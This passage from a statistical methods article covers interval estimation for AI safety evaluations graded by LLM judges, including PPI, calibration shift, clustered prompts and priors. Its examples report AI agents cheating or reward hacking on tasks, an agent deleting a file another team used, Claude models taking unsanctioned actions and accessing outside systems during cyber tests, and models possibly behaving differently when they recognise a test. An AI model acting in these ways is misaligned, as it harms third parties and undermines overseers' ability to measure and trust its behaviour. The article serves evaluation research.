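Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in Science in 2023, does not use a confusion matrix. The judge grades a large set of outputs, and people grade a smaller random sample that the judge has also graded. The estimate is

judge's average on the large set + average of (human grade − judge's label) on the small set.

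For Model A, the judge's average is 0.843 and the average difference is 0.047, which add up to 0.89. The sampling variance has one part for each average. The part from the average difference is small if people and the judge usually agree, even when their disagreements all go the same way.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's labels by a constant λ in both averages. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human grades. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance. For Model A's net score, this λ is about 0.59 when judge grades are unlimited.

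Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, worked out how precise any such estimate can be. Their efficient estimator replaces each judge label with the average human grade of the calibration outputs that received that label, as in the last column of the table above. With two grades and large samples, this estimator, the best-tuned PPI++ and maximum likelihood all have the same variance, which is the smallest that any well-behaved estimator can have. Ordinary PPI has a larger variance, and the plug-in correction has a larger variance than ordinary PPI unless the judge is perfect.

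In tests on simulated sets of 2,000 outputs with 20, 100 or 200 human labels, the efficient intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. According to the variance formulas, with 100 human labels they are 12 to 24% narrower when half the outputs are positive and 36 to 47% narrower when a tenth are, so the advantage is largest for rare categories such as unsafe outputs.

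When the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) were both 60%, the plug-in intervals were about ten times as wide as the efficient ones. The large-sample formulas predict a factor of only about five. The extra width probably comes from calibration sets in which the estimated denominator of the correction, Se + Sp − 1, is close to zero by chance.

Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, judged by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. With 41 to 49 human labels, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

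| Method | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient estimators | 0.27 to 0.30 | close to 90% |
| Ordinary PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| Plug-in | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |

Without a judge, the same number of human labels would give an interval width of roughly 0.24 to 0.26 by the normal approximation. These judges were only moderately better than chance, so even the best method did not produce noticeably narrower intervals by using them. The main benefit of the efficient estimators here was that a bad judge made their results only slightly worse.

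Lee and colleagues' earlier condition for a judge to beat human labels alone applies only to the plug-in correction. In large samples, a well-tuned estimator is at least as precise as an estimate from the same human labels alone. The table gives the lengths of 95% intervals with 300 random human labels and unlimited judge grades, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Method | Model A, net score | Model A, unsafe rate | Model B, net score | Model B, unsafe rate |
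|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.078 | 2.3 points | 0.101 | 4.9 points |
| Plug-in | 0.076 | 3.6 points | 0.078 | 3.9 points |
| Ordinary PPI | 0.067 | 2.8 points | 0.069 | 3.2 points |
| Efficient | 0.053 | 1.9 points | 0.060 | 2.9 points |

If a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge grade, the efficient estimator needs 93 human labels and about 1,000 judge grades to give an interval of length 0.10 for Model A's net score. Together these cost as much as 103 human labels, compared with 181 for human grading alone and 229 for the plug-in design.

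### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

A developer may need only to show that the unsafe rate is below some limit t. Feng and colleagues turn this into a test that certifies a model only if the data reject the hypothesis that its failure rate is t or higher. They first convert the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag outputs from a model exactly at the limit:

t′ = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·t.

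They then lower this figure to allow for sampling error in the judged outputs and in both error rates. For a 5% risk of certifying a model that should fail, the cut-off is

t′ − 1.645·√[t′(1 − t′)/n + t²·Se(1 − Se)/m1 + (1 − t)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0],

where m1 and m0 are the numbers of unsafe and other outputs in the calibration set. The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share than this.

Suppose a developer tests Model A against a limit of 5%, with 10,000 judged outputs and 300 random human labels, of which 3 are for unsafe outputs. If the estimated error rates are exactly right, t′ is 5.3% and the cut-off is 3.1%. The judge flags 2.15% of outputs, so the model passes. Because the estimated rates can be wrong, the chance of passing is about 76%. A test using only the 300 human labels would pass Model A more than 99% of the time, so the judge makes this test worse.

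Feng and colleagues derive a condition for the judge to help, which becomes harder to meet as the model gets safer. In their experiments, a larger language model judged whether small ones had correctly classified comments from the Jigsaw and Hate Speech datasets. They also used the SafeRLHF data to test whether Alpaca-7B's outputs were safe. The rate of wrongful certification stayed near the intended 5%. With a good judge, their test certified acceptable models more often than a test using only human labels, but versions based on PPI usually did better still.

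None of the practical methods performed as well as a test that used the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues call this shortfall the Oracle Gap, and it also produces the precision limit. They warn against using the same data to choose a judge and measure its errors, since the best-looking judge's results will be partly due to chance.

They describe the 5% guarantee as holding in finite samples, but their theorem adds error terms that shrink only with the square root of each sample size. With three unsafe calibration outputs, those terms could be larger than the 5% itself. They say the approximation may fail when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial bounds then.

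### Limiting the judge's error rates

When human labels are scarce, an estimated error rate can be far from the truth. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict how far the estimates can go. Their method has three steps:

1. Use the calibration set and a flat prior to compute a 75% credible interval for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate.
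2. Write down the joint probability of all the human and judge labels as a function of the failure rate and the two error rates.
3. Find the values that make this probability highest, keeping both error rates inside their intervals.

The limits reduce variance but introduce bias when the true error rate lies outside them. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version in which the analyst fixes both error rates in advance. A mistake about the false-positive rate shifts the estimate (1 − θ1)/θ1 times as much as an equal mistake about sensitivity, or 99 times as much for Model A. With 300 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, their formula implies that assuming a false-positive rate half a percentage point too high lowers Model A's estimated unsafe rate by almost 0.6 points, while the same mistake about sensitivity lowers it by about 0.006 points.

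On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the efficient estimators, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. A second version, which sorts outputs by the judge's confidence and applies the limits separately in each group, gained more from the grouping than from the limits. Its mean squared error was up to 23% lower than its rivals' on Jigsaw and more than 30% lower on SafeRLHF when labels were scarce.

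The theory does not cover the version used in these experiments, because that version computes the limits from the same human labels that enter the likelihood. The main results also concern the error of the estimate, not the coverage of an interval, so an evaluator who has promised an interval of a given length would need to check coverage separately.

### Bayesian corrections

A prior on the error rates works much like these limits, but it makes implausible values improbable instead of forbidding them. Some values are impossible, though, and a correction that allows them can give absurd results. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a classifier labels 10 of 100 companies as webshops. A check of ten companies puts the classifier's miss rate at 20% and its false-positive rate at 40%, so the plug-in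 formula estimates that there are −75 webshops.

One method is to draw confusion matrices from Dirichlet posteriors and discard any that imply a negative count. Correcting the labels with each remaining matrix gives a set of totals, which form the posterior. In the example, the posterior average is 5 webshops, with a wide spread. The method works for any number of categories and any weighted total, so it applies directly to the net score.

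Meertens and colleagues compared corrections in a simulation based on the tax returns of 18,939 companies. They estimated the total turnover of webshops, with both error rates set at 5%. The table shows the mean squared error in units of 10¹⁵ squared euros.

| Correction | 50 checked companies | 2,000 checked companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Plug-in | 46.3 | 5.4 |
| Bayesian, flat prior, impossible values allowed | 72.8 | 5.5 |
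| Bayesian, flat prior, impossible values excluded | 46.9 | 5.5 |

With 50 checked companies, every correction was less accurate than making no correction, but with 2,000, all of them reduced the error by almost 90%. In the small sample, excluding impossible values made the flat-prior analysis much better, but only about as good as the plug-in formula. A tiny calibration set is useful for showing that the raw figure may be badly wrong, but much less useful for producing a better one.

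Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead give PPI a Bayesian form. They draw the judge's average and the average difference from separate posteriors and add each pair of draws. The resulting intervals are almost identical to the ordinary PPI ones. For judges that give a few discrete labels, they recommend a "chain rule" estimate, which goes from label to grade. Extended to three grades and the net score, it works like this:

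1. Draw the proportions of the three labels from a Dirichlet posterior based on all the judge's labels.
2. For each label, draw the proportions of true grades from a Dirichlet posterior based on the human grades of calibration outputs with that label.
3. Multiply and add to get θ1, θ2 and θ3, and compute Δ = θ3 − θ1.
4. Repeat many times and find the HPD interval from the sorted draws.

This method needs only Dirichlet draws and avoids the Gibbs sampler, so it is nearly as simple as Costa and Ponte's original method. Each simulated data set takes a fraction of a second, so the average-length criterion is also practical to compute.

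The prior matters more here than in a survey because there are now four Dirichlet distributions. Suppose people grade 300 of Model A's outputs and the counts match their expected values. If every prior parameter in the second step is 1, the estimated net score is 0.877 and the estimated unsafe rate is 1.6%. The true values are 0.89 and 1%. Hofer and colleagues set each parameter to 1 divided by the number of categories, which gives estimates of 0.886 and 1.2% in this example.

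*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) is an example from AI security of correcting for judge error when calibration data are missing. It compares an expert ranking of security risks with 6,639 reported incidents, which language models had sorted into 20 categories. Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts for precision (the share of a category's labels that are right) and recall (also called sensitivity). Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in vector databases.

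All 323 direct precision checks used incidents from software vulnerability databases. For the 342 incidents from a database of wider AI harms, the analysis used a flat prior instead of assuming the same precision. After correction, most categories had 90% intervals that spanned ten or more rank positions. These wide intervals fairly describe what the data can support. Assuming the same precision for all incidents would have narrowed them without better evidence.

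The classifier behind the ranking also never used the label "out of scope", although about 38% of the human-checked incidents belonged there. Lambros and Wilson point out that scaling up a count by its recall cannot recover a category that the classifier never predicts. An evaluator would have the same problem with a judge that never gives the intermediate grade, because the confusion matrix would have no inverse. The chain rule estimate would still work, because people grading a random sample of the outputs labelled safe or unsafe would find the intermediate ones.

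### Which methods handle three grades

Feng and colleagues' tests and Shen and colleagues' constrained likelihood handle only two grades, so an evaluator could use them for the unsafe rate but not for the net score. Both groups leave finer grading scales to future work.

The plug-in correction extends to any number of grades through the full confusion matrix, but each added grade means more error rates to estimate from the same human labels. Lee and colleagues tried the correction on 1,000 simulated conference papers graded from strong reject to strong accept, with 200 calibration labels and a judge that tended to choose middle grades. The judge put 312 papers in the "weak accept" category, where the true number was 250. The correction brought the average estimate down to 265 but raised the standard error for that category from 2.4 to 11.8.

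PPI needs no change for the net score, because it works with any numerical coding. PPI++ is no longer fully efficient with three grades, because one constant cannot set three label values separately. The loss is small for Model A. With 300 human labels and unlimited judging, PPI++ gives an interval of length 0.054, compared with 0.053 for the fully efficient estimator. Estimating a separate average for each label helps more when the middle label is far from the middle of the human scale, as in the Broadwaters' comparison.

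### When the calibration set comes from somewhere else

So far the efficient estimators look better on almost every count, but Lee and colleagues prefer the plug-in correction because calibration sets often come from a different source than the outputs under evaluation. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators collect them once and reuse them for later models, which may be safer or more dangerous than the first.

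Suppose an evaluator calibrates the judge on a very large sample of Model A's outputs and then uses it to grade Model B, whose true unsafe rate is 5%. The judge's confusion matrix is the same for both models. The table shows the estimates calculated from the example matrix.

| Method | Estimate for Model B | What must be the same for both models |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, full matrix | 5.0% | Share of each true grade that gets each label |
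| Ordinary PPI | 3.8% | Judge's average error |
| Efficient or chain rule | 2.0% | Share of each label that has each true grade |
| Human labels only | 1.0% | Unsafe rate |

The efficient estimator gives the worst estimate of the three methods that use the judge. It assumes that 37% of flagged outputs are unsafe, as they were for Model A, but 80% of Model B's flagged outputs are unsafe. More labels of either kind from the same sources would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The problem does not show in the net score, because the two models have the same true net score and every method estimates it to be between 0.89 and 0.91.

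Lee and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which true accuracy was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. Only the plug-in estimate stayed unbiased. When calibration accuracy was 25%, their settings imply that ordinary PPI would estimate test accuracy at 40%, and the method that goes from label to grade would estimate it at 32%. Chen and colleagues do not dispute this. Their proofs assume that the calibration outputs are a random subset, and they leave other cases to future work.

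A balanced calibration set causes the same problem. If the set contains 100 outputs of each true grade, 93% of those that the judge labels unsafe will really be unsafe, compared with 37% among Model A's outputs. The plug-in correction can use such a set without adjustment. The other methods can use a sample enriched with unsafe outputs only if the evaluator knows how likely each output was to be chosen for human grading and weights it accordingly. That is possible when the evaluator samples more heavily from outputs with certain judge labels, but not when the unsafe examples come from another model or an old collection.

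### When the error rates change too

The plug-in correction assumes that, for each true grade, the judge makes the same errors at the same rates in both sets. This is most plausible when the sets differ only in how often each grade occurs. It is doubtful when a new model writes differently, attackers use new wording (as in the outputs rewritten as stories), or the prompts change language or subject.

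The mix of safe outputs can also differ between models. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.2% of plain refusals and 5% of safe but detailed answers. In the calibration set, five-sixths of the safe outputs are refusals, so the overall false-positive rate is 1%. Only half of a new model's safe outputs are refusals, which raises the rate to 2.6%. If 1% of outputs are unsafe in both sets and the judge catches 80% of them, the plug-in correction estimates the new model's unsafe rate as 3.0%, ordinary PPI as 2.6%, and the efficient estimator as 1.7%. The plug-in correction is furthest from the true 1% here, although the unchanged unsafe rate helps the other two.

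This kind of change is likely in practice, because developers often train newer models to give safe partial help where older ones refused. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes judge biases related to an answer's position, its length, and whether it comes from the judge's own model family. A judge calibrated on another company's model may therefore also have different error rates on models from its own family.

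One remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for groups of outputs, such as refusals and detailed answers, and then average the corrected results, weighting each group by its share of the new data. Lee and colleagues suggest this for short and long responses. In the refusal example, it would give exactly 1%. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the same idea to PPI and reports considerably shorter intervals when the judge's accuracy differs between groups. However, every group needs its own human labels, and the evaluator has to know which groups matter.

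*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* tries to relax that last requirement by adjusting the judge's probabilities to be right on average within many overlapping groups, including groups nobody has named. The adjustment reduced these errors on benchmarks where judges choose between two answers. However, it still estimates the truth from the judge's score, so it could become inaccurate if harm becomes more or less common within a group.

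The safest design is to have people grade a random sample of the new model's own outputs and to use the efficient or chain rule estimator. Neither kind of change then matters, because the calibration set and the test set come from the same population. But every model needs its own human labels. For ten models like Model A, reaching an interval of length 0.10 for each net score would cost as much as about 1,030 human labels in total, compared with 369 for a plug-in correction with one shared calibration set.

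An evaluator who chooses the cheaper design should check the judge on a fresh sample from each new model, but a small sample can miss a serious change in the judge's error rate. In the refusal example, the judge would wrongly flag about two of 200 fresh safe outputs at the old error rate and five at the new one. An evaluator who treated five or more false alarms as evidence of a change would detect this one only about 60% of the time, even though it is large enough to triple the estimated unsafe rate.

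## Which population does the interval describe?

Even when every label is right, an interval describes only the population that produced the data. If a company surveys a random sample of its customers, that population is all of its customers. The population is less clear in AI evaluations, because evaluators usually write the prompts themselves, often to provoke bad behaviour, and may run each prompt many times.

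In one evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Under a flat prior, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 11.5% to 35%. A reader could take that as an estimate of any of three things:

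- **Exact prompts:** how often the model would do this if the institute ran the same challenge again.
- **Similar prompts:** how often it would do this across other challenges of the same kind.
- **Real use:** how often it would do this in the work that customers give it.

The interval is valid only for the exact prompts tested. The 43 runs of one challenge count as a single draw from the population of similar prompts. The interval applies even less to real use, because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models.

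### What repeated runs add

Each output gets a score of −1, 0 or 1, and μj is the average score that prompt j would have over unlimited runs. Scores vary because prompts have different averages and because the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. If V is the total variance of a single output's score and B is the variance of μj between prompts, the within-prompt correlation is ρ = B/V. It is 0 when every prompt has the same average and 1 when repeated runs of a prompt always get the same score.

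With K prompts and m runs of each, the variance of the estimated net score is

B/K + (V − B)/(K·m) = V/(K·m) · [1 + (m − 1)·ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative. Extra runs shrink only the second term on the left, so the effective sample size cannot exceed K/ρ.

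The table gives the formula's results for 25 scenarios with 40 runs each, for a model with the same overall mix as Model A (1% unsafe, 9% intermediate, 90% safe). The lengths are for 95% intervals calculated with the normal approximation.

| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 4.9 | 20.5 |
| Effective sample size, out of 1,000 | 204 | 49 |
| Interval length needed for the exact prompts | 0.040 | 0.030 |
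| Length from one Dirichlet-multinomial model | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Interval length needed for similar prompts | 0.094 | 0.193 |
| Chance that the Dirichlet-multinomial interval contains the net score for similar prompts | 62% | 33% |

Pooling all 1,000 outputs in one Dirichlet-multinomial model gives an interval that is slightly too long for the exact prompts tested and much too short for similar prompts. The interval is also too short for real use, where it may be centred in the wrong place.

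The average-length criterion inherits the problem. Its sample size of 723 for a length of 0.10 assumes independent outputs. At ρ = 0.5, an evaluator who runs every prompt five times needs about 430 prompts and 2,170 outputs. With fewer than about 360 prompts, no number of runs is enough. One output from each of 723 different prompts does the job at any value of ρ, so repeats make sense mainly when prompts are expensive to create. If a new prompt costs a and a run costs c, the cheapest number of runs per prompt is

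m = √[(a/c)·(1 − ρ)/ρ].

When an elaborate scenario costs 100 times as much as a run, this gives 30 runs per scenario at ρ = 0.1 and 10 at ρ = 0.5.

### Models that treat the prompts as fixed

The method of Hariri and colleagues, which gives every prompt its own Dirichlet prior, is for the exact prompts. Write wk for the weight of grade k. Under a flat prior with three grades, the estimated proportion of grade k for prompt j is

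pjk = (xjk + 1)/(m + 3),

where xjk counts how often the grade occurred in m runs. The score for the prompt is sj = Σ wk·pjk, summed over the grades, and the results for the whole test are

mean = (1/K)·Σ sj,

variance = 1/[K²·(m + 4)] · Σ (Σ wk²·pjk − sj²),

where the outer sums run over the prompts. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, the mean is the average net score, and each term in the variance is the survey model's variance of a coded answer, calculated for one prompt.

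The variance does not account for the evaluator's choice of prompts. As m grows, it falls to zero, even for a test with a single prompt. That is correct for the quantity Hariri and colleagues define, an average over the test's own prompts. They also recommend not declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. For equally uncertain models, this requires a gap about 40% larger than an ordinary 95% test does. The larger gap gives extra protection against run-to-run noise, but the rule still does not account for the choice of prompts.

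As described earlier, the flat prior pulls the estimate towards zero when there is one output per prompt. The effect is still noticeable with 40 runs per scenario. Suppose a model is always safe in 24 scenarios and always unsafe in the 25th. Its raw net score is 0.92, but the formulas give 0.856 ± 0.020, an interval that excludes the raw score.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, also treat the prompts as fixed, but they estimate more than the average unsafe rate. With two grades, each prompt's unsafe rate has a beta posterior, and drawing from all of these posteriors gives a posterior for any summary of the rates, such as the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold or the rate for the worst prompt. If 25 prompts have 40 runs each and no output is unsafe, the pooled upper bound on the unsafe rate is 0.3%. Under a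 flat prior for each prompt, the bound for the worst prompt is 14%. That figure is high partly because of the flat priors, but also because 40 clean runs are weak evidence about any single prompt.

They also caution that if the judge is itself random, the estimated rate for a prompt describes the model and judge together, and repeated runs alone don't separate the two.

### Allowing for the choice of prompts

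Clustered standard errors are the simplest way to estimate the rate on similar prompts. With equal numbers of runs, the evaluator averages the scores for each prompt and treats the K averages as the data:

standard error = (standard deviation of the K averages)/√K.

The averages already contain both kinds of variation, so the evaluator does not need to estimate ρ. With 25 prompts, the multiplier for a 95% interval should be 2.06 instead of 1.96, because the standard deviation is uncertain.

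This interval works badly when failures are rare and concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose 4% of possible scenarios always produce unsafe outputs and the rest never do. A random set of 25 scenarios has a 36% chance of containing no bad ones, in which case the interval runs from 0 to 0. If the set contains exactly one, the interval for the unsafe rate is 4% ± 8.3 points, which extends below zero.

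A hierarchical Bayesian model avoids both results. It assumes that the proportions for each prompt come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters κ·θ1, κ·θ2 and κ·θ3. The θs are now the average proportions over all similar prompts, and κ measures how alike the prompts are. Under this model

ρ = 1/(κ + 1),

so correlations of 0.1 and 0.5 correspond to κ = 9 and κ = 1. Hariri and colleagues' flat prior amounts to fixing κ at 3 and each θ at one-third. A hierarchical model estimates them from the data instead:

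1. Draw θ and κ from their posterior given the counts for all prompts. This takes Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of simulation methods that includes the Gibbs sampler.
2. For each tested prompt, add its counts to κ·θ and draw its own proportions from the resulting Dirichlet distribution.
3. Average the tested prompts' net scores to get a draw of Δ for the exact prompts, and take θ3 − θ1 as a draw of Δ for similar prompts.
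4. Repeat many times and find the HPD interval for each.

One fit gives both intervals, so a reader can see how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. In the example with one bad scenario out of 25, the data suggest a correlation near 1, so each scenario counts as roughly one observation. Treating each scenario as exactly one observation gives an interval for the unsafe rate from 0.9% to 19.6%. However, one bad scenario provides little information about κ, so the prior on κ matters, and an evaluator should try more than one prior.

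In Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova's simulations, described earlier, Bayesian intervals performed better for small sets of independent questions. Hariri and colleagues write that Bayesian methods also handled clustered questions better in that work. For a few hundred varied prompts, clustered standard errors are probably good enough and much easier to check. With a few dozen prompts or rare failures, the hierarchical model seems worth the extra effort.

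### Twenty-five scenarios for twenty models

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of its runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using.

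According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal does not give the total number of runs. There must have been more than five runs per scenario, because with five the average would be a multiple of 0.8%, which 4.1% is not. The interval is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

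Opus 5.5 would score about 4.1% over 25 scenarios if it cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the others. Astra's 0.8% is equivalent to a fifth of one scenario, so the gap between the two models is less than one scenario's worth of cheating. If the whole gap comes from one scenario, it is well within the sampling error for a new set of 25. The difference would be significant under a sign test, however, if Opus 5.5 cheated more often than Astra in six scenarios and less often in none.

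Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash faced the same scenarios, so the right standard error for the gap between their cheating rates comes from the 25 per-scenario differences. The gap is at least five of these standard errors, however the cheating was distributed across scenarios. The tracker can therefore distinguish the models at the top and bottom of its ranking, but not necessarily models ranked next to each other.

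Low scores also don't rule out habitual cheating in rare situations. Because Astra's rates in the 25 scenarios add up to 0.2, its rate in any one of them is at most 20%. But if Astra would always cheat in 5% of all similar scenarios, a set of 25 has a 28% chance of containing none of them. With none observed, a flat prior gives an upper bound of 10.9% for the share of scenarios in which Astra habitually cheats. Running the same 25 scenarios another thousand times would barely change this bound.

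There may be even fewer than 25 independent scenarios, since those in the same environment share files, tools and instructions. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers could calculate a standard error from the 11 environment averages.

### When are two prompts similar?

Both clustered standard errors and hierarchical models assume that the tested prompts are random draws from a larger set. Hand-written prompts don't meet this assumption, and small changes to them can matter a great deal. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its chess ability and left a chess engine available to it. The model used the engine in all 20 runs. Under a flat prior, there is a 95% probability that its rate of engine use on that prompt is above 87%. When Hoang added a definition limiting "your own ability" to the model's own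 reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five runs. The first interval applies to the exact prompt tested and did not predict the model's behavior on a close variant.

The same happens on a larger scale. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs, which works out at one per combination. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions against it became stricter, although the stricter wording increased cheating in four models. Each rate comes from 506 runs, which would give an error of about four points if the runs were independent. The 24.5-point drop is six times as large.

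More tasks or runs under the same instructions would not have revealed this effect, because all of them share the wording. If an evaluator uses L different wordings across the whole test, the variance also includes the variance between wordings divided by L. The evaluator cannot estimate that term with only one wording.

Replacing the prompts can shift results just as much. DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.40 on *AIR-BENCH Live*, but the interval for as many independent draws as the original set had prompts is at most ±0.026. The new prompts plainly came from a different population, though both sets served the same purpose.

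An evaluator can make "similar" more definite by reporting who wrote the prompts and what instructions and list of topics they were given. The interval then applies to prompts that the same procedure would produce. A second team could write its own set from the same instructions, and the difference between the two results would show how much they depend on who writes the prompts.

### From test prompts to real use

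If evaluators know what users ask for, they can reweight the results. They sort both test prompts and real requests into groups, estimate Δ within each group, and average:

Δ(real use) = Σ dg·Δg,

where dg is group g's share of real requests. In the Bayesian version each group has its own Dirichlet posterior. The computer draws from all of them, applies the weights and collects the totals.

Suppose an evaluator grades equal numbers of outputs from jailbreak attempts and from plainly worded sensitive requests, and finds that 8% of the first group and 0.5% of the second are unsafe. Overall, 4.25% of the graded outputs are unsafe. In real traffic, 0.1% of requests are jailbreak attempts, 2% are sensitive, and the other 97.9% are ordinary requests, which the evaluator did not test. The two tested groups contribute 0.018 percentage points to the overall unsafe rate in real traffic. If only 0.02%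 of ordinary outputs were unsafe, they would contribute slightly more than that. Reweighting corrects the mix of the tested groups, but the overall rate may still depend mostly on the ordinary requests that were not tested.

Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. Sensitive requests make up 95% of the traffic in the two tested groups, so estimates for that traffic rely mainly on half of the data. By a standard approximation, the effective sample size is 550 instead of 1,000, without accounting for repeated runs.

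The choice of population can change a rate by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access found three of them, or one in 47,000. A later scan of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found all four, or one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to do this, so the second rate is a poor estimate of the risk from an agent with internet access. All four cases came from evaluations built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. An interval that treats them as four independent events would be far too narrow.

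Attackers are a further difficulty because they adapt their requests to what the model does. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that fixed prompts and non-adaptive attacks create a false sense of security. The summary of Zou's talk gives an attack success rate of 100% and a rate of one violation in every 25 chats, which can both be true only if they count different things. A rate per chat describes the average attempt, but a patient attacker cares about the chance of eventually succeeding. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model's safeguards. Treated as a simple proportion, that figure is precise to about 0.01 percentage points, but the attempts came from 4,508 people, only 1,179 of whom ever succeeded. The figure describes those contestants and their methods, not the public.

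Agents that work together are another departure from the test setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied networks of 256 agents and found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. By those figures, the overall rate would be about 6% if a tenth of agents had a cheating neighbour and 23% if half did, and tests of single agents cannot show this effect of neighbours. Agents in a network are also not independent, and even if the correlation between them is only 0.1, 256 agents provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

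User reports come from real use, but they rarely have a denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified incidents, and its classifier rates 121 of them as severe. These counts can't be converted to a rate without the number of uses and the share of incidents that people report. The reports are more useful for finding kinds of failure that an evaluator's prompts have missed.

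### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model would treat the same request in the same way during a test and in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes. Suppose a model recognises a test with probability a, has an unsafe rate of u when it does, and a rate of v when it does not. The measured rate is

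a·u + (1 − a)·v.

If the measured rate is 1% and the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, v is 5% when it recognises 80% of tests and 20% when it recognises 95%. Adding prompts of the same kind only makes the estimate of the measured rate more precise.

A test can also overstate the rate of unsafe outputs in ordinary use. In the four incidents that Anthropic describes, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this may attack systems that it would leave alone if it thought they were real.

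Evaluators could compare outputs in which the model mentions being tested with those in which it does not. That comparison is hard to interpret, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the prompts that look most artificial may also be the most extreme. Replaying real requests makes recognition less likely and the sample more representative. However, evaluators have to find enough dangerous requests, and testing an agent also requires a realistic copy of the systems it was working on.

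## Can earlier results and early stopping save items?

Evaluators often have results from an earlier version of a model, and they can look at the grades as they arrive. Using the earlier results or stopping early could reduce the number of outputs they need. But old results help only if the new version behaves like the old one, and stopping early can change what a 95% interval guarantees.

### Last quarter's posterior as this quarter's prior

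Costa and Ponte say their method has the advantage of being easy to update, because the posterior from one survey can serve as the prior for the next. In their Mexican example, updating shortens the interval from 0.168 in the first quarter to 0.120 in the second.

The update adds the two quarters' counts, as if the company had surveyed everyone at the same time. The first quarter supplies about half the weight in the second quarter's estimate. If customers' opinions changed in between, the shorter interval describes a mixture of the two quarters.

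Using the old posterior as the prior can hide a dangerous change in AI outputs. Suppose a developer graded 2,000 outputs from Model A and 20 were unsafe. An update then gives the model Model B's proportions, including a 5% unsafe rate, and 10 of 200 new outputs are unsafe. With a (1, 1, 1) prior, the new outputs alone give a 95% interval of 2.7% to 8.9%. With the old posterior as the prior, the interval is 1.0% to 1.9%, which excludes the true rate. The estimate would reach 4% only after the developer had graded about 5,900 new outputs.

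The average-length criterion does not detect a mismatch between the earlier results and the new data. With a prior this strong, the net score's interval meets an average-length limit of 0.10 without any new outputs. A better safeguard is to check whether the old posterior predicted the new data. Here it predicts about two unsafe outputs in 200, with only a 0.02% probability of ten or more.

### Giving old results less weight

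A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1. With count data, this means multiplying each old count by a before adding it to the original prior. If a is 0.05, the 2,000 old outputs count as 100, and an interval of length 0.10 for Model A's net score takes about 80 new outputs instead of 180.

It is hard to choose a before seeing the new data, as Bennett, White and colleagues (2021), in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, point out. One of their solutions sets it by how well the old and new results agree:

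a = 2 × min(P, 1 − P),

where P is the probability that the new rate is higher than the old one.

A mixture prior instead allows for two possibilities:

(1 − m) × old posterior + m × flat prior,

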